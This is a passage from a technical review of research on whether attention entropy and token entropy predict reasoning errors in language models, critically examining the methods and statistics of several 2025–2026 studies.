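A depth-matched test would hold the puzzle's depth and list length fixed and measure entropy at the same step in every trace, before the first error. It would check whether traces that later fail already have higher entropy than traces that succeed. An AUROC well above 0.5 would mean that entropy helps predict which traces will fail even when depth is fixed. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that the correlation of about −0.7 comes from depth, and that counting steps would predict failure just as well. Puzzles like those of Guo and colleagues would suit this test because Llama-3.1-8B solved about 415 of the 1,500 puzzles at depths 21 to 30, which gives enough successes and failures to compare. Scores based on token probabilities need a similar check against trace length.

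Establishing that spreading attention causes the errors would take a different test, in which researchers change the attention but keep the puzzle the same. They could sharpen attention in deep puzzles, by scaling up the attention scores or keeping only the highest ones, and see whether the error rate per step falls. They could also flatten it in shallow puzzles and see whether errors appear early. In the closest experiment, Guo and colleagues cut Llama-3.3-70B's context window from 128,000 tokens to 8,000, and the horizon stayed at 27 or 28 steps. But the traces averaged 1,423 tokens, so nearly all of them still fit in the shorter window and the cut probably changed attention very little.

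Sharpening attention lowers entropy even when it concentrates the weight on the wrong state, and sharpening it too much prevents the model from combining information. An intervention experiment would therefore need to measure the weight on the correct state as well as the entropy. If errors fell only when that weight rose, entropy would be a by-product of the failure. It could still work as a warning if it also passed the depth-matched test.

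## How attention entropy varies with difficulty, head and token

Attention entropy varies for many reasons other than failure. Some problems produce diffuse attention before the model generates any tokens. Some attention heads are diffuse on every task, and entropy rises and falls from token to token even in a correct solution. An average over heads, layers and tokens combines these effects, so a high value has several possible causes.

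### Difficulty before the reasoning starts

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, measured attention entropy on 200 problems in each of six models with 2.6 to 7 billion parameters. The problems came from benchmarks of school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They computed the entropy of each head's attention weights over the input and averaged it over heads and layers. They measured each problem's difficulty by how many of 14 models solved it.

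The correlation between entropy and this count was between −0.41 and −0.48, depending on the model. A high count means an easy problem, so attention was more diffuse on harder problems. Difficulty accounts for 17 to 23 percent of the variation in entropy (the square of the correlation).

This result is about difficulty and bears on failure only indirectly. Suppose a model's own success correlates at 0.5 with the number of models that solve a problem, and entropy is related to success only through difficulty. With the average correlation of −0.43, entropy and success would then correlate at −0.43 × 0.5 = −0.22. If half the answers are wrong and entropy is roughly normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62. Such a score would help a little to identify hard problems. But if attention is measured at the end of the prompt, as in the paper's other measurements, two attempts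 at the same problem get the same score, even if one succeeds and the other fails.

Prompt length could also produce part of the correlation. Usama and Chang used raw entropy, whose maximum rises with length, and reported no control for length. If one benchmark has longer prompts and harder questions than the others, entropy and difficulty will correlate across the whole set even if they are unrelated within each benchmark.

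The researchers mainly wanted to explain why the internal representations of different models are more alike on hard problems than on easy ones. They suggest that diffuse attention gives every model a similar blend of the input. Mathematics does not fit this explanation, because there the similarity between models was lower on hard problems (0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on easy ones (0.89). They argue that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so successful models resemble each other. That could explain the high similarity on easy problems, but not the lower similarity on hard ones. They do not give separate entropy correlations for mathematics, the subject of much of the work on reasoning traces.

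Diffuse attention at the start can also mean that the model still has reasoning to do. *Attention Maps Know When to Think* (2026) examines this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, on the task of marking the part of an image that a description refers to. Entropy over the image regions was higher on hard examples, and high entropy predicted which examples would benefit from written reasoning before the answer.

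### What an average over heads hides

Averaging the heads' weights before computing entropy gives a different result from averaging their entropies, and the difference has a meaning of its own:

H(ā) = (1/M) Σ H(aₘ) + D

Here aₘ denotes the attention weights of head m out of M, ā denotes the average of those weights across heads, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the heads' weights differ. Averaging the weights first gives an entropy of 2 bits for four heads that each put all their weight on a different token, where D is also 2 bits. It gives the same entropy for four heads that each spread their weight evenly over the same four tokens, where D is zero. This method therefore cannot distinguish heads that have lost focus from heads that focus on different parts of the text.

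Averaging the entropies first, as Guo and colleagues did, avoids this problem but still combines heads that behave very differently. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) identifies four heads in Qwen3-0.6B whose entropy stayed above 0.5 on all 11 tasks tested, and three whose entropy stayed below 0.06. In the examples shown, the low-entropy heads attended to neighbouring tokens, while the high-entropy heads picked out tokens that mattered for the reasoning. Diffuse attention is therefore normal for the high-entropy heads, and probably useful.

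Other diffuse heads are less helpful. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied three small models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In one of them, a head in the first layer spread its attention almost evenly over earlier tokens such as punctuation and prepositions. The useful diffuse heads in Qwen3-0.6B are also in the first few layers, so neither a head's high entropy nor its layer shows whether it gathers relevant information.

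Zhang and colleagues also found heads in the middle layers whose focus moved through the reasoning trace in the same order as the final answer while the model wrote it. When a trace contained several solutions or a check of the first one, some heads followed more than one of them at once. Dividing attention evenly between two solutions adds 1 bit to a head's entropy, even when nothing has gone wrong.

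Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, provide evidence of how much an average can lose. Their measure of spread is

1 − Σ aᵢ²

which is the chance that two tokens drawn at random, in proportion to their attention weights, are different. It is zero when all the weight is on one token and approaches 1 when the weight is spread evenly over many. It can also be less sensitive to length than Shannon entropy. For the head described earlier that keeps 0.9 of its weight on one token, the measure is 0.19 whether the rest covers 100 positions or 10,000, although its Shannon entropy rises by more than half.

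The team expected diffuse attention to accompany errors because training changes attention weights more easily when they are spread out. Training may therefore not yet have settled a diffuse head for this kind of input. The team compared successive training checkpoints of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, and found that attention spread fell on facts the model had just learned, but only by about 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

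Averaged over all heads, the measure predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.74 across five models and five question-answering datasets. It reached 0.80 to 0.82 in the three Qwen3 models but only 0.54, close to guessing, in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's heads did carry information about errors, but the plain average lost it. The researchers showed this by fitting a logistic regression that gives each of the 1,024 heads its own weight. Trained and tested on the same dataset, the regression reached 0.88 on general-knowledge questions, 0.86 on questions that require combining several passages, and 0.74 on medical questions.

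Across the models, however, a regression fitted on one dataset did no better than the plain average on another. This may be because different heads matter for different tasks, or because the regression learned which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong.

Ostmeier and colleagues found the most informative heads mainly in the middle layers, whereas Guo and colleagues found their strongest correlation in the last quarter of the layers. Puzzle depth may have produced much of that late-layer correlation. The difference is consistent with this explanation, since Ostmeier and colleagues' datasets do not vary puzzle depth, but it is weak evidence because the tasks and models also differ.

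### Attention entropy and token entropy at the same position

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* compares attention entropy and token entropy for each token in Qwen models' mathematical reasoning. The researchers split each response's tokens at the median of each entropy, which gives four combinations of high and low entropy.

| | Low attention entropy | High attention entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Low token entropy | Routine reasoning: "need", "equation", "so", "because" | Operations and relations: "divide", "minus", "part", "possible" |
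| High token entropy | Planning and changes of direction: "Maybe", "Wait", "First", "Then" | Formulas and branching points: "frac", "sqrt", "theta", "However" |

A word such as "Wait" has high token entropy because the model could have continued in several other ways, but the model's attention can still be concentrated on a few earlier positions. A word such as "divide" can be easy to predict from the sentence so far even though the model's attention is spread over many earlier positions.

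Over 97,995 tokens, the correlation between attention entropy and token entropy was −0.19, so one accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in the other. If both were normally distributed, a correlation of this size would mean that about 56 percent of tokens had one entropy high and the other low. Token entropy concerns the choice of the next token and attention entropy concerns the use of earlier text, so neither can replace the other, and a rise in one does not confirm a warning based on the other.

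The researchers averaged the heads' weights in a single layer before computing entropy, so high attention entropy may reflect differences between heads. Their word lists are illustrations and do not show whether any of the four combinations is more common in wrong answers.

The two measures also gave different results when used to select tokens for training. Researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning but updated it only on the fifth of tokens with the highest attention entropy. Training failed in five of eight runs, often with very short responses. The other three averaged 12.3 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 5.8 percent for training on all tokens and 1.8 percent for training only on the fifth with the highest token entropy. Across four benchmarks, however, the token-entropy method matched the average for training on all tokens. The 12.3 percent leaves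 out the failed runs and so overstates what the method would normally achieve, but it suggests that tokens with diffuse attention can be useful for learning.

Attention entropy also changes during a solution. In one trace the researchers plotted, it was high while the model set up the problem, fell during routine algebra, and rose again when a new step began. Token entropy instead peaked at a mistake, where the model wrote "x-2=e". If attention entropy often follows the pattern in this trace, a short trace could have a higher average than a long one simply because the setup takes up a larger share of it.

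### Attention to evidence in images

Questions about images make it easier to test whether attention has left the relevant material, because people can mark that material in advance. In *Don't Blink* (Raghu and Pandev, 2026), annotators drew boxes around the evidence in 300 questions from each of the benchmarks MathVista, HallusionBench and MMMU-Pro. The researchers ran three reasoning models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and measured the total attention weight on the boxes rather than attention entropy.

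They measured it only in the six layers where attention best located the evidence in a separate set of images. These were the first six layers in the two Qwen models and layers 15 to 20 in GLM-4.6V-Flash. Averaging over all layers would have diluted the signal with layers that locate the evidence poorly.

In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, attention to the evidence fell by 57 to 91 percent between the first token of the reasoning and the last token of the answer. This fall is normal, since about 80 percent of the answers analysed were right. It is also partly expected, because the text grows while the image stays the same size. In the Qwen models, the marked regions' share of the attention that remained on the image rose.

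Right and wrong answers differed in how much attention remained on the image, but the pattern depended on the benchmark. On HallusionBench, which uses altered images to mislead models, attention to the image was lower throughout wrong answers. On MathVista, it started higher in wrong answers than in right ones and usually ended lower. The analysis leaves out 325 of the 2,700 responses because they reached the token limit, 200 of them in repetitive loops. The excluded responses may include many of the clearest failures.

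Token entropy gave a more consistent signal. Averaged over the whole response, it was higher for wrong answers in all nine combinations. For the smaller Qwen model on HallusionBench, the averages were 0.69 bits for wrong answers and 0.39 for right ones. For the larger Qwen model on MathVista, they were 0.44 and 0.35. Token entropy over the final answer alone was much less reliable, and for GLM on HallusionBench it was lower for wrong answers.

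Raghu and Pandev then tested whether attention improves error prediction. They fitted a logistic regression on one benchmark and tested it on another, which gave 18 tests across the three models. Token entropy alone scored AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.85. Adding image attention as a predictor raised the AUROC in only 4 of the 18 tests, and the average change was −0.061 for GLM, −0.009 for the smaller Qwen model and −0.014 for the larger one.

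The comparison gives token entropy an advantage, however, because a regression with a single input ranks answers in the same order whatever benchmark it was fitted on, unless the sign of its coefficient changes. With several inputs, the ranking also depends on their relative weights, which can be wrong for a new benchmark. The result therefore shows that the weights do not transfer well, but does not show how much the attention inputs would add on a task the regression was fitted on.

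Within MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of expert-level questions, there is some evidence that low token entropy was a less reliable sign of a right answer when the model had paid little attention to the image. The effect was clear for GLM and the larger Qwen model. It did not appear on MathVista, perhaps because a model that has read the numbers off a diagram can finish the algebra without it. The individual groups are very small. Among GLM's MMMU-Pro answers with low token entropy, 33 percent were wrong when the model had paid little attention to the image and 6 percent when it had paid more, but the 33 percent comes from only about six answers.

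Raghu and Pandev also tried rejecting the 5 percent of otherwise accepted answers with the least attention to the image. This lowered the error rate among accepted answers in 6 of the 18 tests, by up to 1.9 percentage points, and raised it in the other 12. They conclude that this check should apply only to tasks that need continued reference to the image. Even that rule is uncertain, because the improvements they list on MMMU-Pro are for GLM and the smaller Qwen model but not the larger Qwen model, even though it had the strongest penalty.

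### A single average and a failing trace

Ostmeier and colleagues' Qwen3 results show that average attention spread can rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong in some models. But we can't tell from this average whether the model lost track of an earlier result, faced a hard problem from the start, or was comparing two solutions.

An average over all heads can also miss a failure that involves only a few of them. If attention entropy rose by 3 bits in ten of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads, the average would rise by 0.03 bits. That is about as much as Guo and colleagues measured in the same model over one ordinary reasoning step, so a monitor that used only the average could not distinguish the failure from an ordinary step.

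Measuring selected heads would avoid some of this. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) examines how models combine evidence from a series of letters, using the heads that give the letters most of their attention. The researchers selected these heads using separate conversations from the ones they analysed, and computed entropy before averaging. Separate data matter because about 51 of 1,024 heads would pass a 5 percent significance test by chance even if none were related to errors.

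The middle-layer heads that Zhang and colleagues found are natural heads to examine in reasoning traces. In one failed mathematics problem, the source of the error was far clearer in these heads than in an average over all heads. But the researchers were explaining an answer they already knew was wrong, which is easier than predicting an error.

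## The level of token entropy as a sign of error

A model produces only one next-token distribution at each position, so token entropy avoids averaging over hundreds of attention heads. But a trace can have thousands of positions, and a score for the whole trace has to combine their entropies. Most studies use the mean, which is often lower for right answers than for wrong ones. However, the mean does not show where the model was uncertain, and at some positions uncertainty is normal or even useful.

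### From output scores to a trace score

At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score z, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 1. At T = 1 their probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the entropy is 0.76 bits. At T = 0.5 the first token's probability rises to 0.98 and the entropy falls to 0.15 bits. Entropies are therefore comparable only if researchers compute them at the same temperature.

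The mean is the sum of all token entropies divided by the number of tokens. The maximum is the entropy at the most uncertain position, and it tends to rise with the trace's length. If each token independently has a 1 percent chance of exceeding 3 bits, a trace of 100 tokens has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one such token, and a trace of 1,000 tokens almost certainly contains one. A sliding window is a compromise between the two. It averages the entropy of a fixed number of consecutive tokens, then moves along by one token and repeats. The trace's score can be the highest of these averages, or the latest one if a program monitors the trace as the model writes it.

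### What a limited interface leaves out

When an interface returns only the top 20 log probabilities, a common solution is to convert them to probabilities and rescale these to sum to 1. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, do this, and note that the top 20 tokens typically hold over 95 percent of the probability. The entropy of the whole distribution splits in the same way as attention entropy does around a sink:

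H = H_b(m) + m × H_top + (1 − m) × H_rest

where m is the probability held by the top 20, H_b(m) is the entropy of the two-way split, and H_top and H_rest are the entropies within the two groups. Rescaling keeps only H_top. Suppose m is 0.95, H_top is 2 bits, and the remaining probability is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens. The true entropy is then 0.29 + 1.90 + 0.50 = 2.69 bits, but the rescaled value is 2. Counting the missing probability as one extra token gives 2.19 bits, which is always a lower bound.

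The error is small when the model is nearly certain of the next token and largest when it is very uncertain. Rescaled entropy over 20 tokens cannot exceed log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, however many continuations are plausible.

This loss may matter little for ranking answers. Sharma and Chopra varied the number of log probabilities used to calculate entropy from 5 to 20. They tested GPT OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The entropy gap between right and wrong answers grew only from 0.574 to 0.600 standard deviations. If the entropies are normally distributed, both gaps correspond to an AUROC of about 0.66. Sharma and Chopra did not test the full vocabulary, although they ran the model on their own hardware. The entropies themselves changed much more than the gap. Wrong answers averaged 0.763 bits with 5 log probabilities, while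 right answers averaged 0.884 bits with 20. A threshold set with 20 log probabilities would therefore accept the typical wrong answer measured with 5.

A user cannot compute token entropy if the interface returns no log probabilities. One alternative is self-consistency, which needs only the final answers. Another is to run the finished text through an open-weight model, but this measures the second model's uncertainty. Some providers also hide the reasoning trace, so any probabilities they return cover only the visible answer. Raghu and Pandev found entropy much less reliable there.

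### A few tokens carry most of the entropy

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated while solving AIME problems. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth exceeded 0.672, which is about 0.97 bits if the logarithm is natural. The lower half therefore contributed at most 0.005 to the mean entropy, while the top fifth contributed at least 0.134, more than 25 times as much.

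The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which connect steps or introduce assumptions. Wang and colleagues call such tokens forks, because the choice of word can change the direction of the reasoning. The tokens with the lowest entropy were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) describes a similar pattern in an earlier Qwen model.

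*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same imbalance in 45.9 million tokens from three DeepSeek models on seven datasets. The 60 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. The paper concludes that mean entropy works as a "soft count" of transition words such as "wait" and "but". A high mean may therefore show only that a model often considers alternatives.

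The mean also ignores where these tokens occur. Suppose two traces each have 1,000 tokens, of which 50 have an entropy of 2 bits and the rest have zero entropy. The uncertain tokens are evenly spaced in the first trace, one in every 20, and consecutive in the second. Both traces have a mean of 0.1 bits and a maximum of 2 bits, but the highest average over any 50-token window is 0.12 bits in the first and 2 bits in the second.

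In *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) sampled 512 answers from Qwen3-14B to each AIME 2025 problem. Neither the mean entropy of all tokens nor the mean over the 0.5 percent of tokens with the highest entropy separated good answers from bad ones, but the sum over those tokens did. They treat a high sum as a sign of good reasoning rather than error.

However, that sum depends heavily on length. It includes the top 0.5 percent of tokens within each trace, so a trace twice as long has twice as many tokens in the sum. Since the mean over those tokens did not separate the answers, length probably accounts for much of the difference. Their training experiments also suggest this. A model trained on the fifth of examples with the highest sums averaged 31.3 percent on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 29.1 percent for the longest fifth and 23.9 percent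 for a random fifth.

### Entropy at the point of failure

A more direct approach is to find the mistake in a failed trace and look at the entropy around it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, using a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on competition mathematics problems. They split each trace into segments at blank lines. Gemini 3 Pro then judged whether each segment was valid given the problem and the preceding text, and people checked the labels. The onset of a failure is the point where an invalid segment follows a valid one.

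More than 85 percent of onsets came in the first 30 percent of the trace. This is partly because wrong traces were much longer than right ones, and most of the extra text came after the onset. A mistake in segment 20 is halfway through a trace of 40 segments but a fifth of the way through a trace of 100.

Average entropy was sharply higher in the onset segment than in the segments around it. Zhu and colleagues show this spike in a graph but don't give its size. Invalid segments also had a higher mean entropy than valid ones overall (p < 0.001). With enough segments, even a small difference can be this significant, so the result does not show how well entropy would identify an individual error.

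Entropy also stayed higher in later invalid segments, but 43.5 percent of the wrong traces had only one invalid segment. The segments after it build consistently on the mistake, so they are labeled valid, and valid segments mostly had low entropy. A program that missed the spike might therefore detect nothing unusual in the rest of the trace.

The spike comes too late to predict the mistake, because a segment's average entropy can be calculated only after the model has written the segment. It could still predict a wrong final answer, often before most of the trace is written. Its usefulness would depend on the number of false alarms, which a graph centred on known mistakes cannot show. For example, if a trace has 100 segments and one of them is a mistake, and spikes occur at the mistake and at 10 percent of the valid segments, only about one alarm in 11 is correct.

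Zhu and colleagues built GUARD, a controller designed to intervene sooner. It checks the first token after each paragraph break and intervenes if that token's entropy is above the 90th percentile for all earlier tokens in the trace. The model then writes three 200-token continuations: an ordinary one, one that starts with "Wait," and one that starts with "Let me reconsider:". GUARD keeps the one with the lowest mean entropy. This trigger could in principle fire before the mistake, but the evidence for the spike comes from averages over whole segments, not from first tokens. First tokens are also often transition words, which tend to have high entropy in correct reasoning too.

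GUARD raised the average accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on eight benchmarks from 51.3 to 59.8 percent. Much of this gain depended on a rule that does not use entropy. Once the model has used 80 percent of its 10,000-token budget, GUARD ends the reasoning the next time the model writes "Wait". Without this rule, accuracy was 53.0 percent. The rule may help simply because a model that runs out of tokens never gives an answer. None of the tabulated ablations triggers the three continuations at random moments, so the value of the entropy signal remains unclear.

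### A stopping rule based on mean entropy

Sharma and Chopra instead use mean entropy to decide when a model has reasoned enough. Their models work on each question in up to four steps of at most 8,192 tokens. After the first step, the program compares the mean entropy with a threshold, the average for right answers on a few example questions. If the entropy is at or below the threshold, the program accepts the answer. Otherwise the model continues.

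They tested GPT OSS 20B, GPT OSS 120B and Qwen3-30B on GPQA Diamond and two years of AIME. In all nine combinations of model and test set, right answers had lower mean entropy than wrong ones. The gaps ranged from 0.66 to 1.95 standard deviations, which correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.68 to 0.92 if entropy is normally distributed. The largest values are the least certain because they come from AIME, where each set has only 30 problems and the models got between 4 and 12 wrong. On GPQA, the equivalent AUROCs were between 0.69 and 0.72.

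Sharma and Chopra report that the rule saved 25 to 50 percent of the computation without lowering accuracy, but the saving is probably smaller. Their AIME figures are all multiples of 1/30, such as 36.7 percent (11 of 30) and 43.3 percent (13 of 30), which suggests that they counted questions stopped early rather than tokens saved. If every question took four equally long steps, stopping 11 of 30 questions after the first step would save 27.5 percent of the tokens.

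The claim about accuracy is also doubtful. For the questions whose answers were accepted, the researchers checked the model's answer after all four steps, not its answer at the point where the program would have stopped it. On GPQA, 94 percent of these final answers from GPT OSS 20B were right. In their separate test of the number of log probabilities, which used only the first step, about 80 percent of the accepted answers were right. If both figures applied to the same run, stopping 38 percent of the questions early would lower overall accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

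The signal was absent in Llama 3.3 70B, which had ordinary instruction training but not the reinforcement learning used for reasoning models. On GPQA, its entropy averaged 0.242 bits for right answers and 0.255 bits for wrong ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.230). Sharma and Chopra conclude that the link between entropy and correctness comes from advanced training.

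A simpler explanation is that Llama was mostly guessing. It answered 55 of the 198 questions correctly, and guessing among four options would get about 50 right. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest, it knew only about 7, so around 48 of its 55 right answers were lucky guesses. No measure of uncertainty can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. A fair test would use questions that Llama can often answer.

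### Short and long windows

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, a method for training models that reason about images and text, argue that the entropy of single tokens is too noisy to locate important decisions. A comma or a formula can have high entropy because there are several ways to write it. A word such as "however" can have low entropy at a major turn in the argument, if the preceding text already makes the turn obvious. They therefore average over a window of w tokens that starts at position t:

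H̄ₜ = (1/w) Σ Hᵢ, for i from t to t + w − 1

They compared windows by their F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). Windows of 4 to 8 tokens scored higher than single tokens, while windows of 16 to 32 included too many routine tokens, which weakened the signal. They plot the scores but do not state the size of the gain. The scores measure how well a window finds tokens that matter to the reasoning, such as "assume" and "conclude", so the gain does not show that windows are better at detecting errors. Each window runs forward from the token being judged, so a program using an 8-token window has to wait for 7 more tokens before it can judge that one.

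Guan and colleagues use a much longer window to detect when a model is going in circles. They divide the mean entropy of the latest 512 tokens by the mean entropy of the trace so far. If this ratio exceeds 2 at the end of a passage, the program stops the reasoning and prompts the model for an answer. Comparing a trace with its own average avoids setting a separate threshold for each model and task.

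Across eight models, this raised accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B improved from 67.6 to 75.5 percent, but the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 32.3 to 24.8 percent on GPQA. With a window of a single token, the larger model still reached 71.7 percent. The long window therefore contributed about half of the larger model's gain, and the rest may come from stopping long traces by almost any rule.

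### Entropy at intermediate layers

The measures so far use the model's final output. Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, look at how the prediction forms inside the model. They use the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the internal state at an earlier layer to produce a provisional next-token distribution. The entropy of this distribution is usually high in the early layers and falls as the prediction settles.

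For each token, they check every fourth layer and find the first at which entropy is at most 0.25 nats. They call this layer the token's collapse depth, a term unrelated to reasoning collapse. To score the whole answer, they divide each token's collapse depth by the number of layers and average the results. In a 28-layer model, an answer of three tokens with collapse depths of 12, 20 and 28 scores 0.71.

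Answers that settled later were more often correct. The researchers sampled 16 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each of 500 mathematics problems and grouped all 8,000 by a score for how late they settled. Accuracy rose from 17 percent in the earliest group to 41 percent in the latest, though the score's AUROC was only about 0.6. The researchers suggest that early settling can be a premature commitment. However, the groups mix answers to different problems, so part of the difference may come from some problems being easier than others.

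Choosing among 16 answers by settling depth gave an accuracy of 63.2 percent on the same problems, compared with 68.7 percent for final-layer entropy and 68.4 percent for the answer's overall probability. Combining settling depth with probability raised accuracy to 71.6 percent, so depth seems to add information that the final output lacks. Calculating settling depth requires access to the model's internal states, so it can't be used with closed models.

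Final-layer entropy also appears to be informative before advanced training, since these experiments used base models that had not been through reinforcement learning. Choosing by final-layer entropy gave Qwen2.5-7B an accuracy of 66.4 percent on the 500 problems, compared with 49.8 percent for a single ordinary answer and 62.8 percent for one generated at low temperature.

### Exploration or confusion

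High token entropy can mean that a model has several good ways to continue, or that it cannot identify a good one. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews studies supporting each interpretation and finds no consensus. It also describes one study in which entropy within the reasoning trace was uninformative and entropy at the first token of the answer was more useful.

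The best evidence that exploration helps comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues changed the temperature separately at high-entropy tokens and at all other tokens. Lowering the temperature, which makes the model more likely to pick its top-ranked token, reduced accuracy on AIME much more at high-entropy tokens than at the others. Raising it moderately at high-entropy tokens improved accuracy, while raising it at the others could turn the output into nonsense. Models therefore benefit from some randomness at high-entropy tokens. But the experiment compares temperature settings across many problems, and does not show that a reasoning trace with higher entropy is more likely to be right.

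The evidence for confusion comes mainly from long stretches of high entropy. In one geometry problem that Guan and colleagues describe, the model found the right answer, made a small arithmetic error while checking it, and then repeatedly wrote "Wait" as it tried to resolve the contradiction. A single "Wait" might look like a normal fork, so the warning sign was how often the word appeared. Accuracy improved in the traces that their method stopped, which suggests that much of the reasoning that would have followed was harmful.

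Problem difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues found that right answers contained fewer high-entropy tokens than wrong ones on easy problems, but more on hard problems. High entropy can still look like a sign of error when easy and hard problems are pooled. Suppose right answers have 20 high-entropy tokens on easy problems and 120 on hard ones, while wrong answers have 40 and 90. If a model solves 90 of 100 easy problems and 30 of 100 hard ones, its right answers average 45 high-entropy tokens and its wrong answers about 84. A threshold based on these averages would reject most of the right answers to hard problems.

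Right answers to hard problems were also longer, which weakens this evidence. A longer answer can contain more high-entropy tokens without having higher mean entropy, so the result may not apply to the mean. Chen and colleagues also trained a model with a reward that discourages high-entropy tokens in wrong answers to easy problems and encourages them in wrong answers to hard ones. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 53.4 to 55.2 percent. The gain is consistent with their account, but they did not compare this reward with one that treats all problems alike.

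Attention might help distinguish the two meanings of high entropy at an individual token. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* interprets high token entropy as a local decision when attention is concentrated and as a more ambiguous state when attention is diffuse, but does not link either to wrong answers. The entropy of later tokens may also matter, since in *ERR+* (2026) entropy fell after an exploratory phase in correct traces but stayed high in incorrect ones.

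A more direct test is to restart the model several times from the uncertain point. If every continuation reaches the right answer, the uncertainty was harmless. If only some do, the choice made at that point affected the answer. If none do, either the mistake came earlier or the problem is too hard for the model. Zhu and colleagues ran this test from the last valid segment before each onset. At least one continuation reached the right answer in just over 20 percent of the failed traces, so for most failures the entropy spike did not mark a point where trying again would have helped.

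## How token and answer entropy change over a reasoning trace

Mean entropy ignores order, so a trace whose entropy falls steadily can have the same mean as one whose entropy falls, rises and falls again. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test whether the way entropy changes over a trace predicts errors better than its average does. A rise partway through could mean that the model has made a mistake. Zhu and colleagues, for example, found an entropy spike where the first invalid segment begins.

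Suppose a program pauses a model after each of four steps, has it complete the solution five times from that point, and computes the answer entropy. In the table below, 3–1–1 means three completions gave the same answer and the other two each gave a different one.

| | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling trace | 2–1–1–1 (1.92 bits) | 3–1–1 (1.37 bits) | 4–1 (0.72 bits) | 5 (0 bits) |
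| Rebounding trace | 2–1–1–1 (1.92 bits) | 4–1 (0.72 bits) | 3–1–1 (1.37 bits) | 5 (0 bits) |

Both traces have a mean entropy of 1.00 bits and fall from 1.92 bits to zero. Only the second rises along the way, by 0.65 bits at step 3, because the answers agree less after that step than after step 2.

### Rises in answer entropy

*Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) used this procedure on traces that averaged about five steps. The main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the problems came from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and MATH-500, a set of 500 harder math problems. A trace is "monotone" if its answer entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next.

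| | Monotone traces | Accuracy, monotone | Accuracy, non-monotone | Wrong answers flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 300 GSM8K problems | 73.7% | 68.8% | 46.8% | 38% | 0.59 |
| Full GSM8K, 1,319 problems | 68.1% | 93.2% | 81.7% | 56% | 0.63 |
| MATH-500 | 27.0% | 63.7% | 30.4% | 84% | 0.64 |

In the last two columns, a non-monotone trace counts as an alarm. The values there for the two full benchmarks were calculated from the published counts. The accuracy gap is almost three times as large on MATH-500 as on full GSM8K, but the AUROC is nearly the same, because the gap depends on how often the model fails. On full GSM8K, 344 of the 421 flagged traces ended in a correct answer, so 82 percent of the alarms were false.

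In the pilot, 69 of the 221 monotone traces were wrong and 37 of the 79 non-monotone traces were right, so flagging non-monotone traces missed 69 of the 111 wrong answers. The paper says 42 non-monotone traces were right, but 42 is the number that were wrong. The correct figure of 37 matches the paper's 46.8 percent accuracy for these traces and its total of 189 right answers.

The number of times entropy rises during a trace predicts wrong answers better than whether it rises at all. On full GSM8K, accuracy fell from 93.2 percent with no rises to 86.4 percent with one, 72.3 percent with two and 63.9 percent with three or more. On MATH-500, it fell from 63.7 percent to 43.4, 24.2 and 9.7 percent over the same counts. The AUROC for the count was about 0.65 on GSM8K and 0.72 on MATH-500, although entropy also has more chances to rise in a trace with more steps. The size of the largest rise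 did not help separate right from wrong answers among the pilot's 79 non-monotone traces.

Some of the signal appears early. In the pilot, checking only the first two changes in entropy gave an accuracy gap of 16.7 points, versus 21.9 for the whole trace, and used 60 percent of the compute. The whole procedure takes about 25 short completions per question.

But the pilot's gap is probably too large. Zhao repeated the test with three more random seeds, using 300 problems each time, and found gaps of 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 points, an average of 9.1. The model also got only 63.0 percent of the pilot problems right, compared with 89.5 percent of the full benchmark. A random sample of 300 problems from the benchmark should differ from it by only about 2 points, so the answers must have been generated or scored differently. This matters most for Zhao's claim about the total fall in entropy, which is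 based only on the pilot.

### What the monotone flag measures

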